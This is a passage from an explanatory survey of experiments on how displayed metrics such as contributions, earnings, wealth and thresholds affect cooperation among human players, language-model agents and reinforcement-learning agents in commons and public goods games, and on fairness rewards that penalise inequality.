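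### The number or the appeal to everyone

Piatti and colleagues took the sentence from work in moral psychology on universalization, the habit of judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They expected it to make the long-term consequences of overfishing more obvious. But the sentence combines that question with the exact number the agents need. They didn't test the number or the question alone, so the experiment can't directly show which caused the improvement.

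GPT-4o's results suggest that the sentence affects behavior through the number it gives rather than as an appeal to restraint. In the fishery, GPT-4o agents kept the fish stock from collapsing for twelve months even without the sentence, but they caught less than they safely could. Each agent caught 71 tons over the year without the sentence and 117 tons with it. An appeal to restraint would be unlikely to increase the catch, but learning that 10 tons a month is safe could easily do so.

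Tests of the models' abilities support the same conclusion. Piatti and colleagues asked each model to calculate the threshold in a series of separate problems, and the models that did better tended to sustain the resource for longer in the game. When the models had to predict the others' catches themselves, their scores explained 82% of the variation in survival time. This is a correlation between models, and stronger models may simply be better at both tasks. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a later study of agents with unequal power, also attributes most failures in GovSim to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. It cites an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents preserved a shared resource better when they explicitly considered the future.

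However, the table shows that the number wasn't enough for every model. Llama 3 70B used it successfully in the fishery and the pollution game but destroyed the pasture in the first month. Mixtral used it successfully only in the fishery. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier in general because agents must track only one quantity, fish, while the other two scenarios involve both a resource and a product.

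Curvo and colleagues found that changing the story could make the threshold sentence unnecessary. They turned the fishery into a shared house in which agents had to remove trash before it made the house unlivable, and kept what they describe as the same mathematical structure. Without a threshold sentence, GPT-4o mini, which had emptied the lake in the first month, lasted all twelve months in the house. Most of the other models that had failed in the fishery also did well. The agents sometimes discussed a rota for taking out the trash, but they never discussed a rota in the fishery. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from their training data that people share household chores.

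The number probably explains most of the improvement for a model such as GPT-4o, but the story and the wording may matter just as much for weaker models. Either way, the sentence has little moral content, because it describes what will happen if everyone takes too much but includes no claim that taking too much would be wrong. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling some agents only that the lake can supply 50 tons this month, and telling others only to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did.

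### A number that agents could work out themselves

Some models stronger than those in the original GovSim experiment, which are now two or more years old, don't need the threshold sentence because they can calculate the threshold from the rules. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 lasted twelve months without the sentence and caught 119.4 tons per agent, compared with the maximum possible 120 tons when it had the sentence. GPT-4o mini lasted one month without the sentence and twelve with it. If agents use the sentence for its information, it should mainly help those that can't work out the threshold themselves, and these results fit that pattern.

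The replication covered only the fishery and had three runs per condition. Curvo and colleagues also write that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the sentence, but their published results show an increase from 1.0 to 7.7 months, with one of the three runs lasting the full year.

Agents can also learn the number from one another. When Curvo and colleagues grouped one GPT-4o mini agent with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the GPT-4o mini agent took 20 tons in the first month. A DeepSeek-V3 agent then proposed a limit of 10 tons each, the GPT-4o mini agent agreed, and the lake survived in all three runs. When four GPT-4o mini agents were grouped with one DeepSeek-V3 agent, they took so much in the first month that the lake usually collapsed before anyone could propose a limit. The threshold sentence may therefore help partly because agents have it before their first decision, whereas they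 talk to each other only afterward.

Piatti and colleagues found that conversation was important even for the models that did best. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more, and in most conversations the agents agreed on limits at or below the threshold. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to test a method for coordinating agents, removes both the conversation and the threshold sentence, but the agents still see the stock and everyone's past catches. According to the paper, the sentence would give agents the reasoning that a coordination method is supposed to produce.

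Newer models can still exhaust a resource when nobody tells them how much they can sustainably take. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), groups of four agents shared an energy reserve that refilled at a rate depending on how full it was. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3, and were told to keep their own electricity supply going. They couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

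All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the fastest rate at which it could refill. When demand exceeded that rate by 20%, agents in the first twelve rounds asked for 1.04 to 1.48 times as much energy as the reserve could replace. Within five to seven rounds, the average reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest, and the agents later suffered from the shortage themselves.

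The agents never saw the ratio of demand to the refill rate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the refill rate but not the information, so their experiment can't show whether seeing this ratio would have helped, though there is some reason to think it might. They calculated that purely self-interested users who valued each round 5% less than the one before would have preserved the reserve, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion. The models behaved as if they gave too little weight to later rounds. Showing them the ratio would help if this was because they didn't foresee the shortage, but not if they foresaw it and put immediate supply first.

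### Losses that the agents don't pay for

In GovSim and the energy experiment, agents that ruin the resource lose their own future income, so an agent may preserve the resource only to protect that income. To find out whether models also value a resource for its own sake, researchers need games in which an agent can ruin the resource without lowering its own payoff.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play a public goods game, a collective-risk dilemma and a common-pool resource game, each with one scripted partner whose rule the model knew. The researchers told the model how each choice would affect an environmental score. This score never affected anyone's earnings, so it was strictly a reported metric. In the common-pool game, it tracked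 changes in the resource's stock.

The researchers then estimated which values best explained the model's choices. Leaving out a constant, they assumed that the model judges an outcome by

$$U = w_1\,\big(s\,Y + (1-s)\,X\big) + w_2\,E - w_3\,|X - Y|$$

where $X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ is its partner's, and $E$ is the environmental score. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ measure how much the model cares about money, the environment and inequality, and their absolute values add up to 1. The altruism weight $s$ is the share of its concern for money that goes to the partner.

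Suppose a model can choose between an outcome with 20 tokens for itself, 10 for its partner and an environmental score of 0, and one with 16, 14 and 10. A model that cares only about its own tokens prefers the first, by 20 to 16. If it gives half its weight to the environment, it prefers the second, by 13 to 10. If it gives that half to reducing inequality instead, it also prefers the second, by 7 to 5. The researchers could estimate the weights by varying such choices across 500 scenarios per game. Their model of behaviour also allowed for random errors, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last action, so they wouldn't mistake a planning error for a preference.

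Without instructions about what to value, the three models gave almost no weight to inequality in any game. Their altruism was also close to zero. In the common-pool game, none gave the environmental score much weight. They gave it more weight in the collective-risk dilemma, and Gemma gave it somewhat more in the public goods game.

The models behaved quite differently in a set of one-off choices adapted from economics and psychology. Their choices put a high weight on the environment and about as much weight on their partner's money as on their own, but still very little on inequality. A designer who relied on such tests would therefore overestimate how much these models would do for the environment in a game where it cost them money.

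A model with a low environmental weight may still conserve the resource out of self-interest, because heavy extraction in the common-pool game also lowers each player's return. The low weight means only that the environmental score gave the model little additional reason to hold back. That makes it less likely that a model would sacrifice its own reward to raise a sustainability or equality score that it merely sees. But each model had only one partner and played for at most five rounds, and models might have behaved differently in a larger group.

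Instructions changed the weights considerably. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about reducing inequality, the estimated weight on inequality averaged 0.98 across the games. When they told the models to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game, where the score measured what was happening to a shared stock.

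## Human groups shown contributions, earnings or wealth

Economists have long tested how information affects people by changing what players see in a game while keeping its rules and payoffs fixed. Most of these experiments showed what each player gave, earned or owned, and only a few showed a social metric for the whole group. Showing contributions generally supported cooperation, while showing earnings reduced it, sometimes even when players could have calculated one from the other.

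### The same round on two boards

In *Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment*, Nikiforakis had 48 students in London play ten rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups of four. Each player had 20 units a round, and each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every player in the group. After contributing, players could spend 1 unit to reduce another player's earnings by 2. Everyone learned the group's total contribution and their own earnings. Half of the groups then saw each member's contribution, and the other half saw each member's earnings.

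These two boards contain the same information. If three players contribute all 20 units and the fourth contributes nothing, one board shows 20, 20, 20 and 0, and the other shows 24, 24, 24 and 44. All players receive the same share of the pot, so for any two players $i$ and $j$, with contributions $c$ and earnings $\pi$ before punishment,

$$\pi_i - \pi_j = c_j - c_i$$

The earnings board ranks the players in the opposite order from the contributions board. A player looking for someone to copy would find the free-rider at the top of the earnings board, where the contributions board would show a generous player.

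Contributions stayed at about half of the endowment when players saw contributions, but fell steadily from the second round when they saw earnings. Two groups, one shown contributions and the other shown earnings, started out almost alike. By the third round, the group shown contributions was giving 20 units per player and the group shown earnings was giving 12.25. In the last round, the group shown contributions gave 20 units per player and the other gave 0.5.

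Players were also somewhat less likely to punish when they saw earnings, though the evidence for this is weak. When they saw earnings, 22% of punishments went to someone who had given at least as much as the punisher, compared with 34% when they saw contributions. Generous players have low earnings, which may make others less inclined to punish them.

Judging from the average payments, players made about 24 units a round when they saw contributions and 19 when they saw earnings, compared with the 20 they would have made if nobody had ever contributed or punished. The difference is large, but it is uncertain because there were only six groups per condition. This may be why Nikiforakis describes efficiency as much lower in his summary but reports no significant difference in payoffs in his conclusion.

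Nikiforakis's *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments* (2010) reports significantly less cooperation and lower efficiency when players see one another's earnings. Bigoni and Suetens's *Feedback and dynamics in public good experiments* (2012) also reports that players contributed less with feedback on earnings than with feedback on contributions.

One possible explanation for the difference, which Nikiforakis suggests in the journal article, is that the format acts as a coordination device, affecting the standard of giving that a group settles on. When the board shows contributions, 20 is an obvious standard, because everyone can reach it at once and anyone who falls short is easy to spot. A board showing earnings has no such standard, because each player earns 32 if everyone contributes fully, but a single free-rider can earn 44.

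In the earlier paper, he instead suggests that seeing earnings leads players to compare themselves with others and compete. He cites market experiments in which players who saw their rivals' profits competed harder than those who saw only their output. On this account, players free-ride to earn the most in their group. Both explanations predict lower contributions when players see earnings, so this result doesn't distinguish between them.

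### What players learn from their own earnings

Contributions can fall quickly even when players can't compare earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin never showed players what their groupmates had earned. Some players saw only their own earnings, and their contributions fell almost twice as fast as those of players who saw only what others had contributed. Of the 40 groups that saw their own earnings, 1 contributed more at the end than at the start, compared with 9 of the 53 that saw contributions.

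The decline therefore doesn't require competition with groupmates. Players can learn from their own earnings that giving loses them money, and Burton-Chellew has argued in several papers that this is mostly what happens in public goods games. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) reviews the experiment, published in 2013, on which he and Stuart West first based this argument.

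One group of players in that experiment chose how many virtual coins to put into a "black box" that paid an uncertain return. They were playing a public goods game with one another, but didn't know that anyone else was involved. Their contributions started at 40% to 50% and fell to about 15%. Contributions fell in almost the same way among players who knew the game and could see what their groupmates gave.

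In a third condition, players also saw what their groupmates had earned, which made it clearer that contributions helped others. If people give to help others, this should have increased contributions, but it reduced them. Burton-Chellew and West concluded that players were mostly learning to earn more for themselves. But this condition also provided the kind of information shown on Nikiforakis's earnings board, which may have shown players how much their gifts helped others, how much better free-riders were doing, or both. Players' contributions depended somewhat on their groupmates' decisions when they could see only those decisions, but not when they could see earnings too.

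#### Why earnings teach slowly in some games

Earnings are a noisy guide to a player's own choices, because they also depend on what everyone else gives. The amount of noise depends on the number of players $N$ and the return $\beta$ that each player gets per token in the pot. If players' contributions vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between a player's contribution and their earnings is

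$$-\frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + (N-1)\beta^2}}$$

A correlation close to −1 means that giving more almost always coincides with earning less, which is easy to notice. When the correlation is near 0, changes in what others give make the cost of giving hard to see. The table combines these correlations with results from Burton-Chellew and West, who had people play the black-box game with computers that contributed random amounts. Each person could contribute up to 20 coins.

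| Players | Return per coin | Correlation | Coins in round 16 | Coins in round 40 of a longer game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.73 | 4.7 | Not tested |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.17 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 0.4 | −0.41 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

In the game with three players and a low return, people had mostly stopped giving by round 16. In the other two games, they were still giving about half of their coins and needed more rounds to learn. The correlation doesn't explain everything, because players in the second and third games learned at similar speeds.

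In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021), Burton-Chellew and West analysed 237 public goods games and found that contributions fell more slowly in larger groups and in games with higher returns.

Taken alone, those results could also mean that people care about others. Each coin gives the other players 0.8 coins in total in the first game, 1.6 in the second and 4.4 in the third, so a generous player has more reason to keep giving in the last two. The black-box results are harder to explain this way, because those players didn't know their coins could help anyone.

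#### The case for social preferences

Camerer (2013) replied to the original experiment in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, arguing that evidence from different experimental treatments, cultures and brain studies shows people are prosocial rather than mistaken. The black-box comparison alone doesn't refute this. As Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge, two groups can follow the same average path for different reasons, and the black box is an extreme case in which players respond only to their own payoffs.

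Other evidence comes from games in which each contributed token returns more than 1 to the person who gives it. Both selfish and generous players should then contribute everything, but many people hold back at first and give moderately more as the game goes on. Learning explains this pattern better than greed or kindness does. People also contribute when their partners are computers, though a critic could reply that they want to help computers too.

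Players gave mixed reasons for their choices. Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked 568 participants, of whom 54% said they mainly wanted as much money as possible and 6% wanted more than other people. Another 28% wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% wanted the group to do well even at their own expense. The researchers emphasise the selfish majority, but the other 40% are enough to affect a group, especially if others copy them.

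Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, argue that falling expectations about others can't fully explain the decline. Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite the paper as finding that people become less willing to match others' contributions as they gain experience. If so, an accurate report that others are still giving might become less effective over time, even if everyone believes it.

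Giving moves individual and group earnings in opposite directions, which matters for a social metric. In a group of four with a return of 0.4, each token a player gives lowers their own earnings by 0.6 but raises the group's average by 0.15. That average is the efficiency metric in different units, so showing players efficiency instead of their own earnings might weaken the lesson that giving doesn't pay. Efficiency would add no information for players who already saw the average contribution $\bar{c}$, because average earnings are $20 + 0.6\bar{c}$. But Nikiforakis found that people can respond quite differently to equivalent numbers.

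### A group average or each member's choice

Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment also provides a rough comparison of a group metric with individual records. Of the 53 groups that saw only contributions, 20 saw each member's decision and 33 saw only the group's average. The researchers expected that players who saw individual decisions might give more, to signal that they were cooperative, or might give less, because they noticed the lowest contributors more than the highest. Language-model agents in Ilami and Heydari's experiment seem to have reacted in the second way.

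The main results were similar with either display. Payoff information sped up the decline in both, and the effects of the information conditions on the rate of decline didn't clearly differ between the displays. Individual records may still have had a modest effect. The two versions ran a year apart and recruited somewhat different students, so the comparison wasn't randomised, and there were few groups. The two expected reactions could also have cancelled each other out.

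*Ignorance is not always Bliss*, an earlier version of Bigoni and Suetens's paper, reports that contributions declined more slowly when players saw individual contributions and earnings as well as aggregate information. It also reports that individuals reacted in substantially different ways. Ilami and Heydari used a similar design, but their agents contributed less when they saw individual records as well as the total.

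People don't always look at such information when they have the choice. Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo (2020) review the few experiments that let players decide what to see. In one, 46% of players were willing to pay 40 cents to see earlier contributions. In another, players could see others' contributions for free and then revise their own, but 12% chose not to look. A metric on a public board may therefore reach only some of its intended audience, whereas experimenters usually show it to everyone.

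### Visible wealth

In the public goods games above, players could often calculate one another's earnings. In the experiment by Nishi, Shirado and colleagues, *Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks*, players could not calculate one another's wealth, because it depended on hidden starting amounts and on dealings with people elsewhere in the network. Displaying wealth therefore gave them new information.

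The experiment had 1,462 participants in 80 online sessions of about 17 people each. Each person started with about five neighbours in a random network. In each of ten rounds, they either paid 50 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 100 units, or gave nothing to any of them. After each round, they saw whether each neighbour had cooperated, and some could drop a neighbour or connect to someone new.

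Average starting wealth was 500 units in every group, but the starting Gini coefficient was about 0, 0.2 or 0.4, where 0 means that everyone has the same wealth. Players could see their own wealth in every condition and their neighbours' current wealth in half of them.

Showing players each other's wealth lowered the cooperation rate by 21 percentage points, the average number of neighbours by about one, and average wealth by about 490 units. These losses occurred even when players started with equal wealth, and initial inequality had no clear effect on cooperation. The harm depended more on whether players could see differences in wealth than on how large those differences were.

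The effect of visible wealth on inequality depended much more on how unequal groups were at the start. When wealth was hidden, the Gini coefficient ended near 0.16 whatever its initial value. Making wealth visible raised the final coefficient by 0.10 in groups that started at 0.4 and by 0.04 in groups that started at 0.2. In groups that started equal, the difference was 0.02 and could easily be due to chance.

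Gächter (2015), in a commentary titled *Visible inequality breeds more inequality*, points out that inequality fell in the most unequal groups whether wealth was visible or hidden. Visible wealth kept it from falling as far, so "more" in the title means more than in groups where wealth was hidden.

As with the equality metric, a poorer group scores as more unequal on the Gini coefficient even if the gaps between players are the same size. Lower wealth alone would have raised the final coefficient from 0.16 to 0.26 only if the groups with visible wealth had finished about 40% poorer. In groups that had started equal, the average gap between players was smaller when wealth was visible, which the Gini coefficient alone does not show.

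Players' decisions also help to explain why inequality persisted. In the groups that started most unequal, people who could see that they were richer than their neighbours had about 47% lower odds of cooperating than those who were poorer. Rich players who had defected tended to keep defecting, so they kept gaining at the expense of poorer players who cooperated. In groups that started equal, people who were richer than their neighbours instead had about 45% higher odds of cooperating. When wealth was hidden, relative wealth had no clear effect. Simulated players who followed these patterns reproduced the changes in inequality.

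Nishi and colleagues suggest that visible wealth may make people see the game as a competition, treat wealth as a sign of status, or fear coming last, but they didn't test these explanations. Gächter connects the result to earlier evidence, including Nikiforakis's, that people become more competitive when individual payoffs are public. He asks whether the effect depends on players being able to change neighbours, and whether ten rounds were enough for visibility to matter in groups that started equal.

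The experiment is sometimes relevant to arguments about publishing inequality, but players saw which of their neighbours were rich, not the Gini coefficient or any other figure for the whole group. A group-wide equality score would show that differences existed without identifying who was ahead, so it might provoke less rivalry. It would also give rich players less reason to feel responsible for a particular poor neighbour, as players in the equal groups may have felt.

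A follow-up with 1,289 people in 100 groups, *Status invisibility alleviates the economic gradient in happiness in social network experiments* (Nishi, German and colleagues, 2023), compared visible and hidden wealth again and also asked players about their well-being. Happiness depended less on wealth when players couldn't see what their neighbours had. Visible wealth may therefore harm players in a way that measures of efficiency and equality don't capture, because both are based only on payoffs.

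### Recognising other players in Cleanup

Records of conduct can have the opposite effect from records of wealth. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), groups of people playing Cleanup cooperated effectively when they could identify one another and track reputations over time, but failed to organise when they were anonymous.

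The identifiable groups had no extra group metric, but their members could tell whether the person cleaning now had cleaned before. Players can't build reputations when they see only an average amount of cleaning. They couldn't build them from Nikiforakis's boards either, because he gave players new numbers every round, so they could see what somebody in the group had done but couldn't link it to that person's earlier actions.

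The groups in Cleanup solved the problem by taking turns instead of dividing the map into permanent territories. Taking turns depends heavily on individual records, since players need some idea of who has already cleaned. In Gallego's follow-up, language models produced rotating schedules mostly when the score to maximise was the worst-off agent's return. The human groups settled on taking turns without such a score, but each player also had a personal reason not to clean all the time.

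McKee and colleagues also trained artificial agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The game rewarded only apples, but the agents also had an intrinsic motivation for reputation, so reputation was a rewarded metric for them. They showed the same difference between identifiable and anonymous groups. The model also predicted where and when groups cleaned, and its agents learned to take turns.

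People may likewise care about reputation for its own sake, or they may use it to influence what others do later. The Cleanup results alone don't separate these motives. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017), in *Evidence for strategic cooperation in humans*, isolated the second motive more directly. They told some players that their groupmates would learn how they had behaved, while preventing players from learning about payoffs or others' behaviour during the game. They found clear evidence that players cooperated strategically, giving more than short-term self-interest would suggest in order to encourage others to give.

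A board of contributions can therefore help before anyone has read it, because players expect others to read it. Players may give in order to look generous, but in a public goods game they can look more generous only by contributing more, which also helps the group. The desire to look good would be more harmful if players could raise their figure without doing anything useful, for example by firing the cleaning beam at clean water.

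Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, report the same contrast between identifiable and anonymous groups. They emphasise that people and artificial agents both took turns, although other solutions were available. They all also worked on the 2021 paper, and the two papers probably describe the same experiment, so the 2025 paper shouldn't be counted as an independent replication.

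### Comparing people with language models

McKee and colleagues' artificial agents responded to identifiability as people did, but the researchers had given them a motive to care about reputation. Language models have whatever motives and habits their training produced, and they didn't respond consistently to individual records in the experiments described earlier. These records stopped the decline in contributions in Hu and colleagues' public goods game, lowered contributions in Ilami and Heydari's, and almost eliminated cooperation in Chen and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma.

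Some of the difference may arise because people and models need to learn different things. Most participants in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment misunderstood the game's payoffs. People can gradually correct this mistake when they see information about earnings, and they contribute less as they do. Three of Huynh and colleagues' models could mostly identify when paying was worthwhile but hardly acted on it, so they would probably learn little from a board showing earnings.

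This might explain why most of the models in Bin Tareaf's comparison started close to the human level but none ended there. In a test of only the opening round, most of the models would have seemed good substitutes for human players. The later rounds matter more for judging the effect of reported metrics, because by then players have had time to respond to the reports.

People may also be more sensitive to redundant information than language models are. People's contributions fell 1.5 percentage points per round faster when they saw their own earnings as well as others' contributions than when they saw only others' contributions. In Bin Tareaf's tests, changing only how information was presented rarely affected the language models, but those tests don't rule out that models respond strongly to earnings in particular.

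Nikiforakis's design would be easy to repeat with language models. After a round, one set of agents would see contributions of 20, 20, 20 and 0, and another would see earnings of 24, 24, 24 and 44. If the models respond only to the information in the numbers, both sets should behave alike. Lower contributions in the second set would suggest that the models, like the students, respond to who appears to be winning. Adding the group's average earnings to both displays would test whether a social metric can offset that response.

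## Equality written into the reward in simulated commons

Experimenters can only infer what motivates people or language models to respond to an equality score as they do. They can set the motives of agents trained by reinforcement learning, because training pushes an agent towards whatever raises its reward. Several teams have included fairness in that reward. Their experiments show what happens to a group under strong pressure towards equality. They can't show whether agents would pursue an equality score that they saw but weren't rewarded for raising.

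### Penalties for falling behind and for getting ahead

Hughes and colleagues adapted a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. At step $t$, agent $i$ receives

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha\,\text{behind}_i^t - \beta\,\text{ahead}_i^t$$

The first term, $r_i^t$, is what the agent earns from the game itself. The quantity $\text{behind}_i^t$ is the average amount by which the other agents have out-earned agent $i$, counting zero for any that has earned less. $\text{ahead}_i^t$ is the average amount by which agent $i$ has out-earned them, calculated the same way. The term with $\alpha$ therefore penalizes the agent for having earned less than others, and the term with $\beta$ penalizes it for having earned more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

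Agents pick apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mostly show who happened to be standing next to a tree. Both averages therefore compare recent earnings, $e$, which are a running total that fades over time:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\,e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here $\gamma\lambda$ is the share of the old total that carries over to the next step.

The strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, so an agent loses far more reward for being behind than for being ahead. Suppose one of five agents has recent earnings of 2 and the other four have 4 each. It trails the others by an average of 2, so it loses 10 points in that step, the value of ten apples. If it were ahead by 2 instead, it would lose only 0.1.

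An agent's penalties depend on what everyone else has earned. If it couldn't see those earnings, its reward would rise and fall for reasons it couldn't observe, and it would struggle to learn which actions to repeat. Hughes and colleagues therefore let agents see every player's recent earnings at every step. This resembles the earnings board in Nikiforakis's experiment, except that falling behind the others directly lowers an agent's reward. The Hughes experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the earnings from the effect of the penalties.

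### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

The researchers tested the two penalties in groups of five, and each worked in a different game. In Cleanup, selfish agents failed to keep the river clean. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, two cleaned consistently and the group collected many more apples. An agent that is ahead can shrink its guilt penalty by cleaning, because this creates apples for the others. Most of the group had to have the guilt penalty, since selfish agents could exploit those that did. The envy penalty didn't help in Cleanup, because an agent that has fallen behind can fine the others but can't make cleaning more attractive to them.

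In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped a lot, even when only one agent in the group had it. That agent fined the others when they took too many apples, and they learned to take fewer. But the group lost so much reward to the fines that its total rose much less than its apple harvest did.

Hughes and colleagues also tried delaying the penalties, and the benefits disappeared. Selfish agents are slow to learn that stripping the trees will hurt them hundreds of steps later, whereas the fairness penalties arrive while the damage is happening. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from an early warning about future losses, and the timing of that warning may have mattered more than equality itself.

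These results date from 2018, and later studies treat inequity aversion mainly as a method to improve on.

### Equality reached by lowering the total

Suppose that agent A earns 1 point per apple, agent B earns 3, and each takes ten. The table compares this with three alternatives.

| Apples taken | A earns | B earns | Total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 each | 10 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| B takes 3⅓, A takes 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
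| B takes 5, A takes 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 1 |
| B takes all 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0.5 |

If B cuts back until both earn 10, equality rises from 0.75 to its maximum of 1, but the total falls by half and A is no better off. If B instead leaves five apples for A, equality also reaches 1 and A gains 5 points. Both outcomes get the same equality score, so an agent rewarded only for equality would have no reason to prefer the better one.

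Under the reward that Hughes and colleagues used, B wouldn't choose to cut back. If we apply their best weights to the final earnings, B's score is 29 when both take ten apples and only 10 after B cuts back. B would gain from cutting back only if $\beta$ were above 1. A has a strong incentive to close the gap, because being 20 points behind puts its score at −90. Suppose A can fire a beam that takes 1 point from A and 50 from B. A single hit leaves A with 9 points and B with −20. This raises A's score to about 7.6, but reduces their combined points from 40 to −11.

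In a small game called Take apples, Hughes and colleagues put two trained agents in separate rooms and gave one twice as many apples. The poorer agent could press a button that destroyed whatever the other hadn't yet collected, but it gained no apples by doing so. Selfish agents never pressed the button, but agents with the envy penalty did. In another game, agents with the guilt penalty gave away their own apples to an agent that had none. Penalizing inequality can therefore lead agents to destroy or to share, depending on which penalty applies and which button is available.

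### When the same apple is worth more to one agent

The example also shows that unequal earnings don't always mean unequal behaviour. A and B both took ten apples, but B looks greedy if we compare only their earnings. In *Fairness over Equality*, first released in February 2026, Demir, Aydın and colleagues tested fairness rewards in games where such differences are built in.

They used Harvest with ten agents and Coins, a game for two agents, one red and one blue. Any coin in Coins is worth 1 point to whoever takes it, but taking the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points. Cooperation therefore means collecting only one's own colour. The researchers added four asymmetries:

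- **Coin values:** one agent earns 1.5 points per coin and the other 0.5. The better-paid agent also loses 3 points when the other takes its coin, while the worse-paid agent loses 1.
- **Coin supply:** when one particular agent takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps.
- **Apple values:** five agents earn 1.5 points per apple and five earn 0.5.
- **Beam size:** five agents have a wider time-out beam than the other five.

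A version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why rewarding equal raw outcomes fails in such games. One prisoner faces between 0 and 3 years, depending on what both do. The other has a prior conviction that adds 5 years to every outcome, so he faces between 5 and 8. If he betrays the first prisoner and the first stays silent, he gets 5 years and his victim gets 3. A reward that compares sentences counts the betrayer as the disadvantaged party and penalises the victim for being ahead.

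Demir and colleagues tested two existing fairness rewards. The first was the inequity aversion reward from Hughes and colleagues. The second, social value orientation, computes an angle from an agent's recent earnings and the other agents' average recent earnings, and penalises the agent when that angle differs from a target. Demir and colleagues set the target at 45 degrees, where the two amounts are equal.

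When apples were worth more to some agents than to others, the agents trained with inequity aversion split them unfairly. Those that got less reward per apple stopped moving, and those that got more collected the remaining apples. An agent that gets less reward per apple falls behind even if it picks as many apples as the others, so it probably received heavy penalties almost whatever it did and learned little from them.

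With social value orientation, low-paid and high-paid agents fired equally often, but the high-paid agents spent more time knocked out. The researchers infer that low-paid agents were targeting them, since removing one narrows the earnings gap. The group-wide Peace metric would not have shown this difference, which the researchers found by calculating Peace separately for each type.

#### What replaced raw equality

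The revised rewards measure each agent against its own record. An agent's recent earnings become

$$\frac{e_i^t - l_i}{h_i - l_i}$$

where $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest values it has reached so far. The result is 0 when the agent is doing as badly as it ever has and 1 when it is doing as well as it ever has. In the prison example, using the best and worst possible sentences, mutual silence gives both prisoners 0.67. After the betrayal, the betrayer has 1 and the victim 0, so the comparison now identifies the right one. Demir and colleagues apply this conversion only inside the fairness penalties, and agents still receive their ordinary rewards from the game.

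They also gave each type of agent its own weight on the fairness penalties, usually larger for agents whose actions affect others more. Each agent now sees the earnings only of agents within view, instead of everyone's, and those agents pass on their latest estimates for the rest.

In Coins with unequal values, selfish learners took coins of both colours and earned about zero on average. Inequity aversion brought partial cooperation, which was weakest for the higher-reward agent. With revised inequity aversion, both agents learned faster and took only their own coins. In Harvest with unequal apple values, the low-reward agents became active again under revised inequity aversion, and the gap in time-outs disappeared under revised social value orientation. Results were similar with wider beams. The original inequity aversion raised returns, peace and sustainability compared with selfish learning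 but widened the differences between the two types of agent, which the revised version removed.

Each result comes from ten training runs, so the main differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers introduced all three changes together, which makes it harder to tell which ones mattered. They also checked the original methods' settings on symmetric games, but chose the new weights to suit each asymmetric game. Some of the advantage may come from that extra tuning.

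The conversion has its own weakness because it uses the best earnings an agent has achieved, which may be well below what it could achieve. An agent that has always been kept away from the good trees could score close to 1 with mediocre earnings. The ranges settled quickly in these experiments, but in a group with entrenched disadvantage, the method might treat that disadvantage as normal.

### Objectives that don't reward cutting back

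Another approach uses a measure of fairness that falls when someone loses and nobody gains. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, train agents to raise the sum of the logarithms of everyone's expected returns, a measure known as proportional fairness. Multiplying the returns together ranks outcomes in the same order. In the example above, the product is 300 when A and B take ten apples each, 225 when both earn 15, 100 when B merely cuts back, and 0 when B takes everything. Taking ten each gives the highest product of any way to divide 20 apples, even though its equality is only 0.75.

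In a Cleanup game with seven agents, groups trained on this objective collected about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for groups trained to maximise total reward. The difference is surprising because the second groups were trained to maximise the quantity being compared. In those groups, only two of the seven agents learned to pick apples, while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8. Xu and colleagues suggest that when each agent receives everyone's reward, it can't easily tell which part its own actions produced. The logarithm gives less weight to rewards for agents that already have a lot, so an agent's own first apples count for more.

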